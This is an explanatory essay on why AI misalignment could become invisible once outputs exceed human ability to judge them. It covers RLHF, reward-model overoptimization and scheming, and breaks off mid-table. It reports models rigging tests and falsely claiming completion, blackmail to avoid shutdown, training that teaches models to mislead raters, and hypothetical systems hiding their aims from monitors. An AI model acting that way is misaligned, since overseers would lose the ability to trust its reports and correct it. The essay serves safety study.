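# Failures that stay invisible once AI outputs exceed human ability to evaluate them

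## How do people check an AI system's work?

AI developers find most bad behaviour by checking what their systems produce. Someone reads an answer, runs a program or follows an argument and judges its quality, and the developer uses that judgment to correct the system or hold back its release. This works while people can judge the work. But language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write research code and run experiments, and a number of researchers expect human checking to fail as the tasks get harder. If it does, a system with a serious flaw could look as good to every reviewer as one without it.

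### Where human judgement comes in

People start checking an AI system's work during training, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a person marks the best one. The developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people will prefer. They then adjust the first model so that its answers score well with the reward model. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want, and it lets a limited amount of human reading guide much more training.

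Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can work with surprisingly little training data. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned to follow instructions this way, took about 50,000 comparisons and 300,000 training episodes, according to Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team and later moved to Anthropic, found it astonishing that this training raised human preference scores as much as making the model over a hundred times bigger. He also said that raters agreed 70 to 80% of the time on this sort of task, so people differed fairly often even over ordinary requests. RLHF also assumes that people understand in detail what the system is doing, as Leike told the podcast host Daniel Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. He did not expect that to hold for systems doing research in bulk.

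Tests with known answers depend less on the rater, but they need ground truth, an answer that someone knows to be right independently of the judgement being tested. Arithmetic problems have one, but for many other questions developers pay people to supply it. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, predicts that this will eventually stop working. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike explains that researchers testing whether a form of assistance helps reviewers want a real task that is too hard for people to judge unaided, but such tasks rarely come with a ground truth to mark the reviewers against. His solution is to plant an error in a real answer, so that only the experimenter knows where the flaw is.

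Developers also read transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did on the way to its result. Transcripts are currently very informative. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that current models often state their intentions in their written reasoning or take obviously deceptive actions. Models already do much of the reading, however. In a later essay, *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reports that Anthropic's model Claude does most of it for his team. The team's preferred measure of alignment is also automated. One model puts another into a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to draw it into misbehaving, and a third model judges the transcript. Leike calls this measure very imperfect but the best available. People can still check the judge's verdicts against the transcripts,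 which is a large part of the reason to trust the scores.

After an AI system is released, people learn about its faults from user complaints, published failures and incident investigations. Release exposes a system to more situations than any test could, but some faults are slow to show. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth gives the example of leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. A laboratory test would have had to run for decades, at large scale, to reveal the harm.

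### Mistakes and misalignment

A reviewer who finds a fault still has to work out what sort of fault it is. If an assistant books a restaurant table for the wrong day because it misread the date, it has made a mistake, since it was working towards what the user wanted but lacked the skill to achieve it. Now suppose someone asks an assistant to check two hundred invoices, and it checks thirty, stops, and reports that all two hundred are in order. The assistant was able to check the invoices, but its behaviour aimed at making the job look finished. This is misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind RLHF, made the same distinction in an interview with Filan (2021), where he described a misaligned system as one that is not trying to do what people want it to do. "Trying" can simply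 describe behaviour that reliably steers towards some outcome, and need not imply an inner life.

An output alone doesn't show why the system produced it. If a software fault had cut the list off after thirty entries, an assistant doing its honest best could have written the same sentence about the invoices. To find the reason, a reviewer needs more evidence, such as the transcript or a set of similar cases showing whether the errors go in every direction or always make the work look better.

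Impossible tasks give clearer evidence, because no honest attempt can succeed. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own figures for impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Lack of skill explains why a model fails such a task, but it is a poor explanation for rigging the test.

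Informed people still disagree about how aligned current AI systems are. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt writes that AI systems oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly have not. Leike's later essay reports that alignment improved greatly over 2025, and that one family of bad behaviours, including blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, fell to essentially zero in Anthropic's models. Both accounts can be true, because Leike relies mainly on audits built around scenarios his team chose, while Greenblatt draws on his own experience and says most of the problems occur in larger and more difficult tasks.

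### Crisp, fuzzy and hard to supervise

How much a reviewer can learn from an output depends on the task. Bowkis and colleagues, building on an earlier essay by Leike, place research tasks on a spectrum. At one end are crisp tasks, which have clear success criteria and on which experts agree. Proving a theorem is the standard example, since each step either follows or does not. Even crisp tasks can be hard to check, and models have already produced convincing but false proofs.

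Tasks that lack clear criteria, called fuzzy tasks, are sometimes still easy to judge. Almost everyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even though hardly anyone could write down the rule for deciding. Human ratings are a sound basis for training on such easily judged tasks.

The problem is hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. For example, if a model behaves honestly throughout a long series of experiments, experts may disagree about what that implies for the next, more capable model in situations the experiments did not include, or they may agree and all be wrong. Adding reviewers helps when their errors are random, because the errors tend to cancel, but ten reviewers who share a blind spot will approve the same bad argument that one would have approved.

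Scientists have often shared blind spots. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, without good evidence, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues infer from this that science relies less on good individual judgement than on repeated correction by results, which works well in physics and less well in fields like psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. They think it works even less well for the safety of advanced AI. Researchers cannot safely give a system the chance to do serious harm to see whether it does, so they study proxies such as honesty tests and then have to judge how informative those proxies are. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, suggests that this lack of safe feedback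 from outcomes may be part of what makes a task fuzzy.

A single job can also mix the categories. Automated testing of a model for bad behaviour requires judgement at each step, even though it looks crisp. A person or an AI system has to choose which behaviours to look for, build the scenarios and interpret what the model did.

### Is checking easier than doing?

One reason to expect human review to last is that a reviewer does not have to be able to do the work. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives an especially clear example. Recovering two 1000-digit prime numbers from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. Problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly belong to a class called NP, and most computer scientists believe that some of them are far harder to solve than to check.

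Leike's 2022 essay extends the principle beyond mathematics. Spectators can see who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could not build. His example from research is NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that once had separate committees judge the same papers. He estimates that writers spend more than 1,000 hours on a paper and reviewers about 12 hours in total, yet the committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, and on 94% where a paper had earned one of the top ratings.

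Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers, which is near the conference's usual rate, would agree 62.5% of the time, so the 77% agreement shows that the reviewers did detect something, but less than the figure suggests on its own. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, since they could share a blind spot. Leike claims only that the principle holds for writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS. He also argues, without relying on these numbers, that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and purely human research would be in trouble too.

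In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth argues that the belief that checking is generally easier than generating rests on a selection effect. People support it by citing NP, which includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is writing a computer program that eventually stops. This is easy to do, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop.

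*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* gives the everyday example that people who know little about software engineering cannot tell good engineers from bad ones. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, uses a similar example to make the opposite point. A website like Instagram takes years to build, but a visitor can quickly check that it works. Both are right, but about different properties of the software. A buyer who cannot program can see that the pages load and the buttons respond, but cannot see whether the site stores passwords safely or whether the next engineer will be able to change the code, and may not know to ask. Leike concedes a similar case, in which customers lack the laboratory equipment needed to judge a nutritional supplement and low-quality products often flood the market.

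In a reply to Wentworth's post on verification, one commenter observes that a buyer can send unclear work back. If it is unclear whether a program will stop, the buyer can ask for one that obviously does. The commenter adds that a security hole may be very hard to find but still easy to confirm once someone points to it. Lay people can fairly easily recognise the malicious behaviour that competitors in the Underhanded C contest hide in innocent-looking code, once someone explains it. Another commenter objects that confirming and fixing flaws one by one does not give anyone grounds to believe that none remain. The exchange also raises an unresolved problem with the evidence. If some flaws stayed hard to recognise even after an explanation, people would mostly fail to notice them, so the absence of known examples proves little.

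Leike's argument is strongest where a quick objective test exists, the buyer can refuse anything obscure, and catching a fair share of the faults is enough, as in most ordinary delegation. Wentworth's is strongest where the reviewer lacks the relevant expertise, has to confirm that nothing is wrong anywhere, or faces a producer who may be exploiting the reviewer's weaknesses. Leike accepts some of this, noting that when code is too dangerous to run before review, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth treats the ease of checking as the root of his disagreement with Christiano, because handing alignment work to AI makes sense if checking is generally easy. Replying to a critic in the comments, he argues that the average case doesn't matter, because a single property that is necessary for survival and hard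 to verify would be enough to block the handover. That seems right for the highest-stakes uses, but people could still safely hand over plenty of less critical work.

### Oversight and thresholds

Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors. Most of these methods use AI assistance. For example, a model might search a long program for bugs, and a person would then check each one it reports. In other proposals, two models debate in front of a human judge.

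A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or regulator has decided in advance that stronger safeguards are due. For instance, a company might commit to tighter security once a model can carry out a serious cyberattack without help.

Leike's talk on hard tasks describes a different kind of limit. As AI improves, it can do increasingly difficult tasks, but the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate does not rise with it. He expects RLHF to start failing around the point where AI can do tasks too difficult for people to evaluate reliably. The evaluation threshold is the point past which evaluators can no longer reliably tell good outputs from bad ones, for a given kind of task and a given review budget (the time, money and expertise that reviewers can spend on one output). Can anyone locate that threshold before an AI system passes it? What, if anything,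 would still reveal a misaligned system beyond it?

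## Why would misalignment stop producing evidence once the work cannot be checked?

The argument that misalignment would become invisible past the evaluation threshold is short, and it is easiest to examine as a list of premises.

1. Developers have to detect a fault before they can deliberately correct it. This is close to true by definition, although a change made for some other reason might remove a fault that nobody knew about.
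2. To detect a fault by inspecting a system's work, someone has to be able to tell good work from bad. This too is nearly a matter of definition.
3. More capable systems do work that is harder to judge, and reviewers do not improve fast enough to keep up. This is an empirical claim, and it would be false if AI assistance improved reviewing at the same pace.
4. The work that is hardest to judge is also the riskiest to get wrong. This is empirical as well, and it depends partly on which jobs people choose to hand over.
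5. No other kind of evidence makes up for what inspection misses. This is also empirical. Researchers who study a model's internal workings, for instance, might find a fault that its outputs do not reveal.

If all five hold, evidence of misalignment gets scarcer as misalignment gets more dangerous. An aligned system and a misaligned one would both leave a clean record, so their developers could not tell them apart. It does not follow that AI systems will become more misaligned.

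### What a falling count of failures can mean

Suppose a company gives 1,000 tasks to each of three successive models. The first model misbehaves on 10% of its tasks, and the later two on 8% each. Each model does harder work than the one before, so the detection rate (the share of failures that reviewers catch) falls from 90% to 50% and then to 10%.

| Model | Real failures | Detection rate | Failures seen | Failures unseen |
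|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 90% | 90 | 10 |
| Second | 80 | 50% | 40 | 40 |
| Third | 80 | 10% | 8 | 72 |

Real failures fell by only a fifth from the first model to the third, and the third model was no better than the second. But the number that got past the reviewers rose from 10 to 72, so the company saw failures fall from 90 to 40 to 8 and would naturally conclude that its models had improved enormously.

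The number of failures seen equals the number of tasks times the failure rate times the detection rate. The company knows how many tasks it set and how many failures it saw, but it knows neither rate. A model that failed only 0.9% of the time, with reviewers who caught 90% of its failures, would also leave about eight on record (1,000 × 0.009 × 0.9 = 8.1). Eight reports could therefore mean nine real failures or eighty, and the company can't tell which without knowing the detection rate. Even a rough lower limit on that rate would help. If the company could show that its reviewers catch at least half of all failures, eight reports would imply at most about sixteen real ones, leaving chance aside.

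A low detection rate still provides some evidence. If the company knew that its reviewers caught 10% of failures, it could tell a model that fails 8% of the time from one that fails 1% of the time, because it would expect about eight reports per thousand tasks for the worse model and one for the better. Misalignment stops producing evidence only when the detection rate falls to around 0.1%, where a thousand tasks would usually produce no reports for either model.

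The company's record does not show why nobody saw the other 72 failures, and the reason determines whether more review would help. If a second reviewer with a week to spare would have found most of them, a bigger review budget would solve much of the problem. But it would change nothing if no available expert could have recognised the failures at any realistic cost.

The example optimistically assumes that every report is correct. If reviewers also wrongly flagged 1% of the third model's 920 good answers, they would add about nine false alarms to the eight real failures. Without ground truth, the company could not tell them apart.

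### Why the detection rate might fall

Paul Christiano described one way this could happen in *What failure looks like* (2019). Some goals are easier to measure than others. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error does not work the same way for helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, because his vote does not show whether he decided well. Machine learning is trial and error on a vast scale, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between what people can measure and what they want.

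Institutions would have the same problem. Police forces might use AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safer. At first the AI could do this by preventing crime, but Christiano suggests that it would eventually do it by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. People would notice some of this and choose better proxies, but as the systems grew more complicated, fixing them would become too hard for human reasoning. He thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. For a while people really would be getting richer, and well-informed people would disagree about whether things were going well.

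Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* explains more exactly where correction breaks down. Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong, and fix it. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers when fewer error messages reach the company dashboard. The developers respond by making the program fail silently, so the dashboard improves while customers have as much trouble as before, and over time probably more. Correction stops because the engineers no longer see faults that they could still fix.

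He argues that RLHF, the training method based on human ratings, has the same effect. If raters reward answers that look good, training removes the faults they notice and favours the ones they overlook. This can happen even with a weak model, because people consistently overlook some kinds of fault and training can exploit that. Whether it happens in practice, and how strongly, is a question for experiments.

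Wentworth's next example involves no bad incentive. Someone asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator for the garage. The design works as promised, and the plans spread around the world. The user never thought to ask whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb, though the model would have said yes. It is debatable whether this is misalignment, since the model did what the user requested. Either way, more testing would not have revealed the danger, because tests of a generator check whether it generates power.

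Wentworth argues that having an AI suggest the questions does not help if people cannot judge its suggestions. His example is a medieval lord at war with someone who knows how to make gunpowder. The lord sees his enemy run water through a pile of dung and mix the product with coal and brimstone, which looks to him like a strange ritual. One AI adviser warns that the powder will explode, and another claims that the ritual lets people see distant places. The lord does not know enough chemistry to judge between them, and hearing them debate would not teach him enough.

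As Wentworth acknowledges, the lord could test the powder, but he would be mixing explosives on the instructions of an adviser he has no reason to trust. A very small batch would have been a fairly safe test, so the story is better evidence that checking can be risky than that it can be impossible. It does show that good advice is of limited use to someone who cannot recognise it. Hiring a human expert doesn't fully solve this problem, because people who cannot judge the work often cannot judge the expert either.

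In 2026, Bowkis and colleagues applied similar reasoning to AI-generated safety research. They expect AI systems to make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers might miss even when they are easy to correct. Training or better tools could help with these mistakes. They also expect that methods for making far more capable systems safe might rest on arguments people cannot follow, in which case a human reader could not identify the error at all. Even if each piece of research were correct, they add, people could combine the pieces wrongly and become too confident that a system is safe.

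### Why the hardest work to check might be the most dangerous

These examples don't show that the unseen failures would be the worst ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes that connection in *AGI Ruin* (2022), which is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities that could go well beyond human ones. He argues that people would want an AGI because it could find plans that they could not find themselves. It would do this by using facts about the world that they don't know, so they could not predict everything the plans would do. If they could, he says, the system would be much weaker than people in that field.

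Yudkowsky compares this to showing someone from the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. Even with a correct drawing, that person would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws nobody had discovered yet. He concludes that if an AI output were powerful enough to save the world from other dangerous AI, having people check it first would not be enough to make it safe to use.

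Yudkowsky's claim is about plans that act on the whole world, and it is much more plausible for them than for mathematics or ordinary software. Such a plan has no single answer to confirm, and it may achieve its stated purpose while having disastrous side effects that nobody thought to look for. The claim would be too strong as a general rule about checking, because people can confirm the prime factors of a number they could never have factored themselves.

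The thirteenth-century observer could turn the machine on and feel the cold air. People judge most technology they do not understand by its results. Yudkowsky objects that some results leave nobody alive to learn from them, so people have to succeed on what he calls the "first critical try". He accepts that researchers can learn a lot from weaker systems beforehand, but he expects many problems to appear only once a system is dangerous. Researchers could deliberately produce those problems early and study them in the laboratory. For that to be enough, he says, they would have to predict the right problems, reproduce them, and find solutions that still work on the dangerous system.

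In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), Christiano imagines people judging AI systems by results for as long as they can. The systems run factories, investments and defence, and people stop understanding the details. Early failures still come to light. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report sales that never happened. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because the enemy can corrupt the city's communications to make everything look fine.

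People respond sensibly to each failure. They penalise the AI systems for frauds discovered later, install more cameras and audit the auditors. This works for a long time, and the systems learn to avoid anything that might eventually look suspicious. But AI systems also come to design, build and maintain most of the sensors, until people have to ask another AI system whether a factory makes household goods or weapons. People train some models to warn of trouble, but these models can always produce a frightening story. Eventually nobody can tell which stories are true, and no report shows when the methods for detecting problems finally fail.

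Christiano presents this as a story rather than a forecast, and in it he assumes that alignment is harder than he expects. The story is useful because the people in it are fairly competent. They keep improving their safeguards, but mostly in response to failures that somebody noticed. Otherwise they have to anticipate problems by thinking about them, which in the story is far too slow.

### Failure with and without deceit

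Most of these accounts do not require an AI system to conceal anything or to know that anyone is testing it. They assume that people train or select systems using a proxy, that the optimisation pressure is strong, and that nobody can judge the work well enough to notice when the proxy diverges from the real goal. The model that designed the fusion generator would have answered honestly if asked. If failures happen this way, better reviewers would help, because a good enough judge could find the fault in the work.

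The second half of *What failure looks like* describes a system that does conceal its aims. If training happened to produce a system that sought influence for its own purposes, that system would score well, because scoring well is a good way to gain more influence. If people then favoured the systems that seemed most straightforward, seeming straightforward would become its best strategy. Christiano says he does not know how often this would happen. One reason for hope is that training changes a model gradually, so the model might settle on roughly the right behaviour before it is sophisticated enough to behave well only to serve its own ends.

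Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, describes a more specific route in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). Companies have commercial reasons to train AI on long tasks such as running a business, and those tasks reward gathering resources and influence. Enough of this training might produce a system that consistently pursues long-term goals of its own. It would then have a reason to behave well during training, so that its goals survived until release. Training based only on results would have nothing to correct, and the goals could drift further. At the start of 2024, Hubinger put the chance of this being a catastrophic problem at 20 to 25%. In 2025 he wrote that it was still his greatest concern, although developers had not yet done enough of this training for the problem to really appear.

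Concealment therefore requires stronger assumptions about the system, which must have lasting aims that differ from its developers' aims, recognise when its behaviour could expose them, and be skilled enough to get past every check. But the work doesn't have to be hard to check for the evidence to mislead. A system could do a thousand easy tasks perfectly, with experts checking every line, and misbehave only when it expected to get away with it. Even if the experts would have caught any failure in those tasks, the record would be misleading because there were none to catch.

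The remedies differ too, because better judges of the output would not expose a system that produces good output on purpose. MIRI argues that people cannot rely on a system's behaviour to learn anything that the system might want to deceive them about. Yudkowsky adds that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts partly trains it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Hubinger is more hopeful about looking inside models. He argues that a more capable model can probably pretend more convincingly during a test, but that it is not clear that it can get better at not thinking about the pretence.

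In practice the two kinds of failure could be hard to tell apart. Christiano sees no clean line between a system whose proxy has broken down completely and one that was never pursuing the proxy. The distinction still matters for the argument because critics who doubt that AI systems will scheme have an answer to the version that depends on concealment, but not yet to the version in which nobody can judge the work.

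### Has this happened yet?

Two Anthropic researchers who take the problem seriously say that AI outputs had not exceeded human ability to evaluate them by the winter of 2025–26. In November 2025, Hubinger wrote that people could still understand what current models were doing by reviewing it directly. Some transcripts were so long and complicated that help from another model was very useful, but he attributed this to the amount of work, not to the transcripts being beyond human understanding.

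Hubinger's statement is about what people can work out with enough time. The evaluation threshold also depends on how much time reviewers have, so someone with ten minutes to check a week of an AI system's work could already be past it. The statement implies that many failures could go undetected at present because nobody checked the work thoroughly, but that few would be beyond experts' ability to detect.

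Hubinger also says that the misaligned behaviour found so far has been the easy kind. The models wrote down their bad reasoning, misbehaved openly, and were fooled by invented scenarios designed to expose them. This is reassuring about the known cases but weaker evidence about the rest, since his list would not include any well-hidden cases. Hubinger himself takes little comfort from it. He uses a scale devised by his colleague Chris Olah, on which alignment might be about as hard as building the steam engine, as hard as the Apollo programme, or harder still. If developers only have to train away faults they can easily detect, he puts the problem at the steam-engine level and expects them to succeed. He thinks there is little evidence so far to rule out the Apollo level.

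Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) similarly describes current alignment work as being "on easy mode". His team can read and understand what its models produce, and relies on this to create training data, study transcripts and measure progress. Once people no longer understand what the models do on many tasks, he expects the work to feel like improving a test score without being able to see the test or fully trust it. He also reports that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, although much of its scalable oversight research focused on them.

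Leike is nevertheless optimistic, because he thinks people do not have to align a vastly superhuman system themselves. They need to build an AI that is about as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to continue the work. They should be able to follow what it does because alignment research is their own field. He expects this AI to emerge through small improvements to existing models, which would let developers adjust their safeguards along the way. He accepts that checking will eventually fail, but expects people to hand over the problem before then. The plan would fail if human-level alignment research already involved too many judgements that people cannot check, as Bowkis and colleagues fear.

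If Hubinger and Leike are right about where things stood, the alignment gains of 2025 all came while people could read the work. The gains are evidence that developers can fix many faults once they see them, but little evidence about faults they cannot see.

### Does trial and error have to either work or fail?

Wentworth's essay divides possible futures into those where trial and error is enough to align AI, and humanity probably survives, and those where it is not. A commenter calls this a false dichotomy, because RLHF fixes some problems and hides others, and trial and error could work well, badly or anywhere in between. If humanity survives above some point on that scale, research on RLHF might get it there. The commenter says Wentworth rules this out by assuming that trial and error either works or fails.

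Wentworth replies that companies already fix the problems people can see. Customers complain, engineers report bugs and testers try out products, whether or not alignment researchers are involved. Extra research on those problems would matter only if this ordinary effort fell just short, which he considers very unlikely. The commenter answers that there is a middle range where RLHF works only after a lot of research, or where finding its failures early leads to better methods.

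When pressed, Wentworth says he puts nearly all the probability on trial and error failing to align AGI. This makes his position clearer but harder to defend, because his examples show how trial and error can fail without showing that it almost certainly will. The commenter also points out that Wentworth relies heavily on a long quotation from Christiano, who considers the effect much less important than Wentworth does.

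The objection is right that the outcome need not be complete success or complete failure. In the invented example, the detection rate fell in steps, and even the third model produced eight failures that the company could study and fix. But a partial success can also remove the evidence of the failures that remain. Suppose the company trained away all 90 failures it saw in the first model and changed nothing else. The failure rate would fall from 10% to 1%, a large improvement. The same reviewers would then see no failures, because the ten that remained were the ones they had missed. If those ten were minor, the company would have solved most of its problem, but if one of them could cause a disaster, the company would have no warning of it, and repeating the process would not help.

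The best answer on Wentworth's side is that if people cannot detect a problem by watching a system, they cannot fix it by watching more, however safe each attempt is. They have to widen the range of problems they can detect, which Wentworth gives as the main reason to study the inner workings of models. Some defenders of trial and error largely agree. One compares it to a wind tunnel, where engineers can test an aircraft safely but still need to know what to measure. Another notes that researchers can sometimes restate a seemingly untestable problem in a form they can test. Researchers can also practise on models with known flaws and on faults that users happen to report. So the disagreement is mostly about how far people can extend what they can detect.

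In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), the writer Max Harms imagines a team of very cautious people overseeing an AI of roughly human ability, which they have trained to accept correction. Harms and Wentworth agree that the team would probably fail to make it reliably safe, but disagree about whether anyone can be sure of that. Harms tentatively gives a 25% chance of disaster from a sudden jump in ability, 50% from deception and 70% from confusion about what the team should be aiming for. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. The chance would be somewhat higher if the risks are linked, which they may well be, since a team that is good at noticing one problem is probably good at noticing others.

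In the discussion below the essay, Harms compares the AI to a student learning algebra. A correct answer might come from cheating or a memorised trick, but a teacher can watch for cheating, set harder questions and ask for explanations, and each test the student passes is some evidence of understanding. Wentworth replies that people who measure a convenient stand-in are usually wrong about how it relates to what they care about, often so wrong that they would do better to ignore the measurement. He thinks fields make progress when enough of the people who use their results can recognise a problem, and that other fields mostly stall or only appear to advance. His claim about stand-ins is hard to accept for algebra, because a student's later work in physics or engineering will show whether the tests measured understanding, but it is easier to accept for an AI system whose work nobody can judge,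 since there may be no later result to compare with the test.

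## Does training on human judgement hide failures from the people who judge?

Training a model on human ratings can lower the detection rate even if the work gets no harder and the raters get no worse. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 answers contain an obvious fault, such as a program that crashes, and another 100 contain a subtle one, such as a made-up statistic. If raters catch 90% of the obvious faults and 10% of the subtle ones, their detection rate is 50%. If training then reduces each kind of fault by the percentage that raters caught, the next 1,000 answers will contain 10 obvious faults and 90 subtle ones. The same raters will catch nine of each, a detection rate of 18%.

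The model now makes half as many mistakes, but nine out of ten of those that remain are of the kind the raters usually miss.

Training can also make a hidden fault more common if the fault makes an answer look better than honest work. Suppose a rater compares an answer containing an invented figure with one stating that no figure is available. Unless the rater looks the figure up, the first answer will often win. The reward model's training data records which answer won but not why, so the model starts giving higher scores to answers with figures. The language model then learns to write more such answers, some with invented figures, so false statements increase along with approval.

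Training on human judgement can hide failures even when the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone. When birds eat the moths they can see, the well-camouflaged ones survive, although no moth tried to hide. Bowkis and colleagues make this argument about AI systems that do research. Human researchers also write to win over reviewers, but training pushes AI systems harder towards a high score, so the errors that remain in their work are more likely to be ones that reviewers miss.

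How much this matters depends on how strongly training optimizes for the judge's approval and how often faulty work looks better to the judge than honest work. Researchers have studied this with human judges and with models standing in for them.

### Pushing too hard on a proxy

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as developers optimize harder for a proxy. They needed far more ratings than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its score, the "gold score", as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its choices between pairs of answers. They then selected or trained language models to score well on the proxy, and tracked both scores.

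The simpler of their two methods is best-of-n selection. A language model writes n answers to a request, and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means more optimisation pressure. They measured this pressure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far the selected answers, as a group, differ from what the starting model would normally write. For best-of-n, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. Its square root, d, is about 2.4 when n is 1,000 and about 3.2 when n is 60,000.

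They found that the gold score, measured from the starting model's average, followed a simple formula:

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here α sets how quickly selection improves the answers at first, and β sets how quickly the improvement wears off. The formula expands to αd − βd², so the gain grows in proportion to d, while the loss starts small and grows with the square of d. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5, and at d = 10 the answers are no better than the starting model's.

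The proxy score kept rising, eventually in rough proportion to d, but Gao and colleagues could not find a formula that fitted it well. For simplicity, the table uses a rise of one point per unit of d.

| d | Gold score | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 8 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

An overseer who sees only the proxy score in the right-hand column would notice nothing wrong. The score keeps rising past d = 5, where the answers start getting worse. The answers are equally good at d = 2 and d = 8, but the score is four times as high at d = 8. At d = 10 the score is the highest so far, but the model's answers are no better than they were at the start.

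These values of α and β are only illustrative. Reaching d = 5 would mean choosing the best of about 200 billion answers, while the largest experiment used 60,000. The formula has decent support within the range the researchers tested. They settled on it after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, they found a similar formula with log d in place of the second d.

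Random noise in the proxy explains part of the gap between the proxy and the gold score, but not why the gold score falls. If a proxy is the true score plus random noise, the answers with the highest proxy scores will tend to be both good and lucky. If the true scores and the noise both follow bell curves, the share of the apparent gain that is real is the variance of the true scores divided by the sum of the two variances. When the variances are equal, an answer that scores four points above average on the proxy will on average be two points better. This luck wastes some of the effort, but the true score still rises whenever the proxy does.

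Gao and colleagues think the gold score fell mainly because selection finds answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model would keep rewarding length well past the point where length helps. Larger reward models and those trained on more comparisons resisted this better.

Later experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar patterns in methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. GPT-4 judged the answers, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well.

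Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a much larger judge, with 70 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either d² or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Developers can therefore decide in advance how far to optimise, because d² should grow roughly in line with that logarithm. Once the number of comparisons is the limit, adding more increases the gain very slowly. Doubling the gain would mean raising that number to roughly the fourth power, so a developer who started with a thousand comparisons would need about a trillion.

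In all these experiments, the judge whose answers were treated as the truth was a model. Gao and colleagues say this leaves out the errors that can arise when human raters choose answers that only appear to be what they want. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

If a reward model has drifted away from what people prefer, developers can find out by asking people to rate the new answers, and they can train a new reward model on those ratings. Gao and colleagues calculate that repeating this should reduce the damage, under some simplifying assumptions. But new ratings from the same people will not reveal a mistake that those people always make.

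### When the judges are human

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with human judges. They used two sets of tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. A person who could also read the passage then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a problem, and a person had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct and could run it and write their own tests.

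For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 people through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. For the programming task, they hired ten computer science or electronic engineering students who knew Python. In each task, the evaluators judged the model's answers to 250 questions, some written before reinforcement learning and some after. They did not know which version of the model had written an answer, and no one saw the same question twice. They were paid more for correct verdicts.

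The researchers trained the reading model separately with two reward models. One learned from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. The other learned from people's verdicts, given without a time limit, on arguments about this kind of reading question. For programming there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so the researchers based the reward on how evaluators checked programs. Evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

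In all three cases people approved more of the answers after training, although the answers were hardly more likely to be correct.

| | Reading, general preferences | Reading, task verdicts | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
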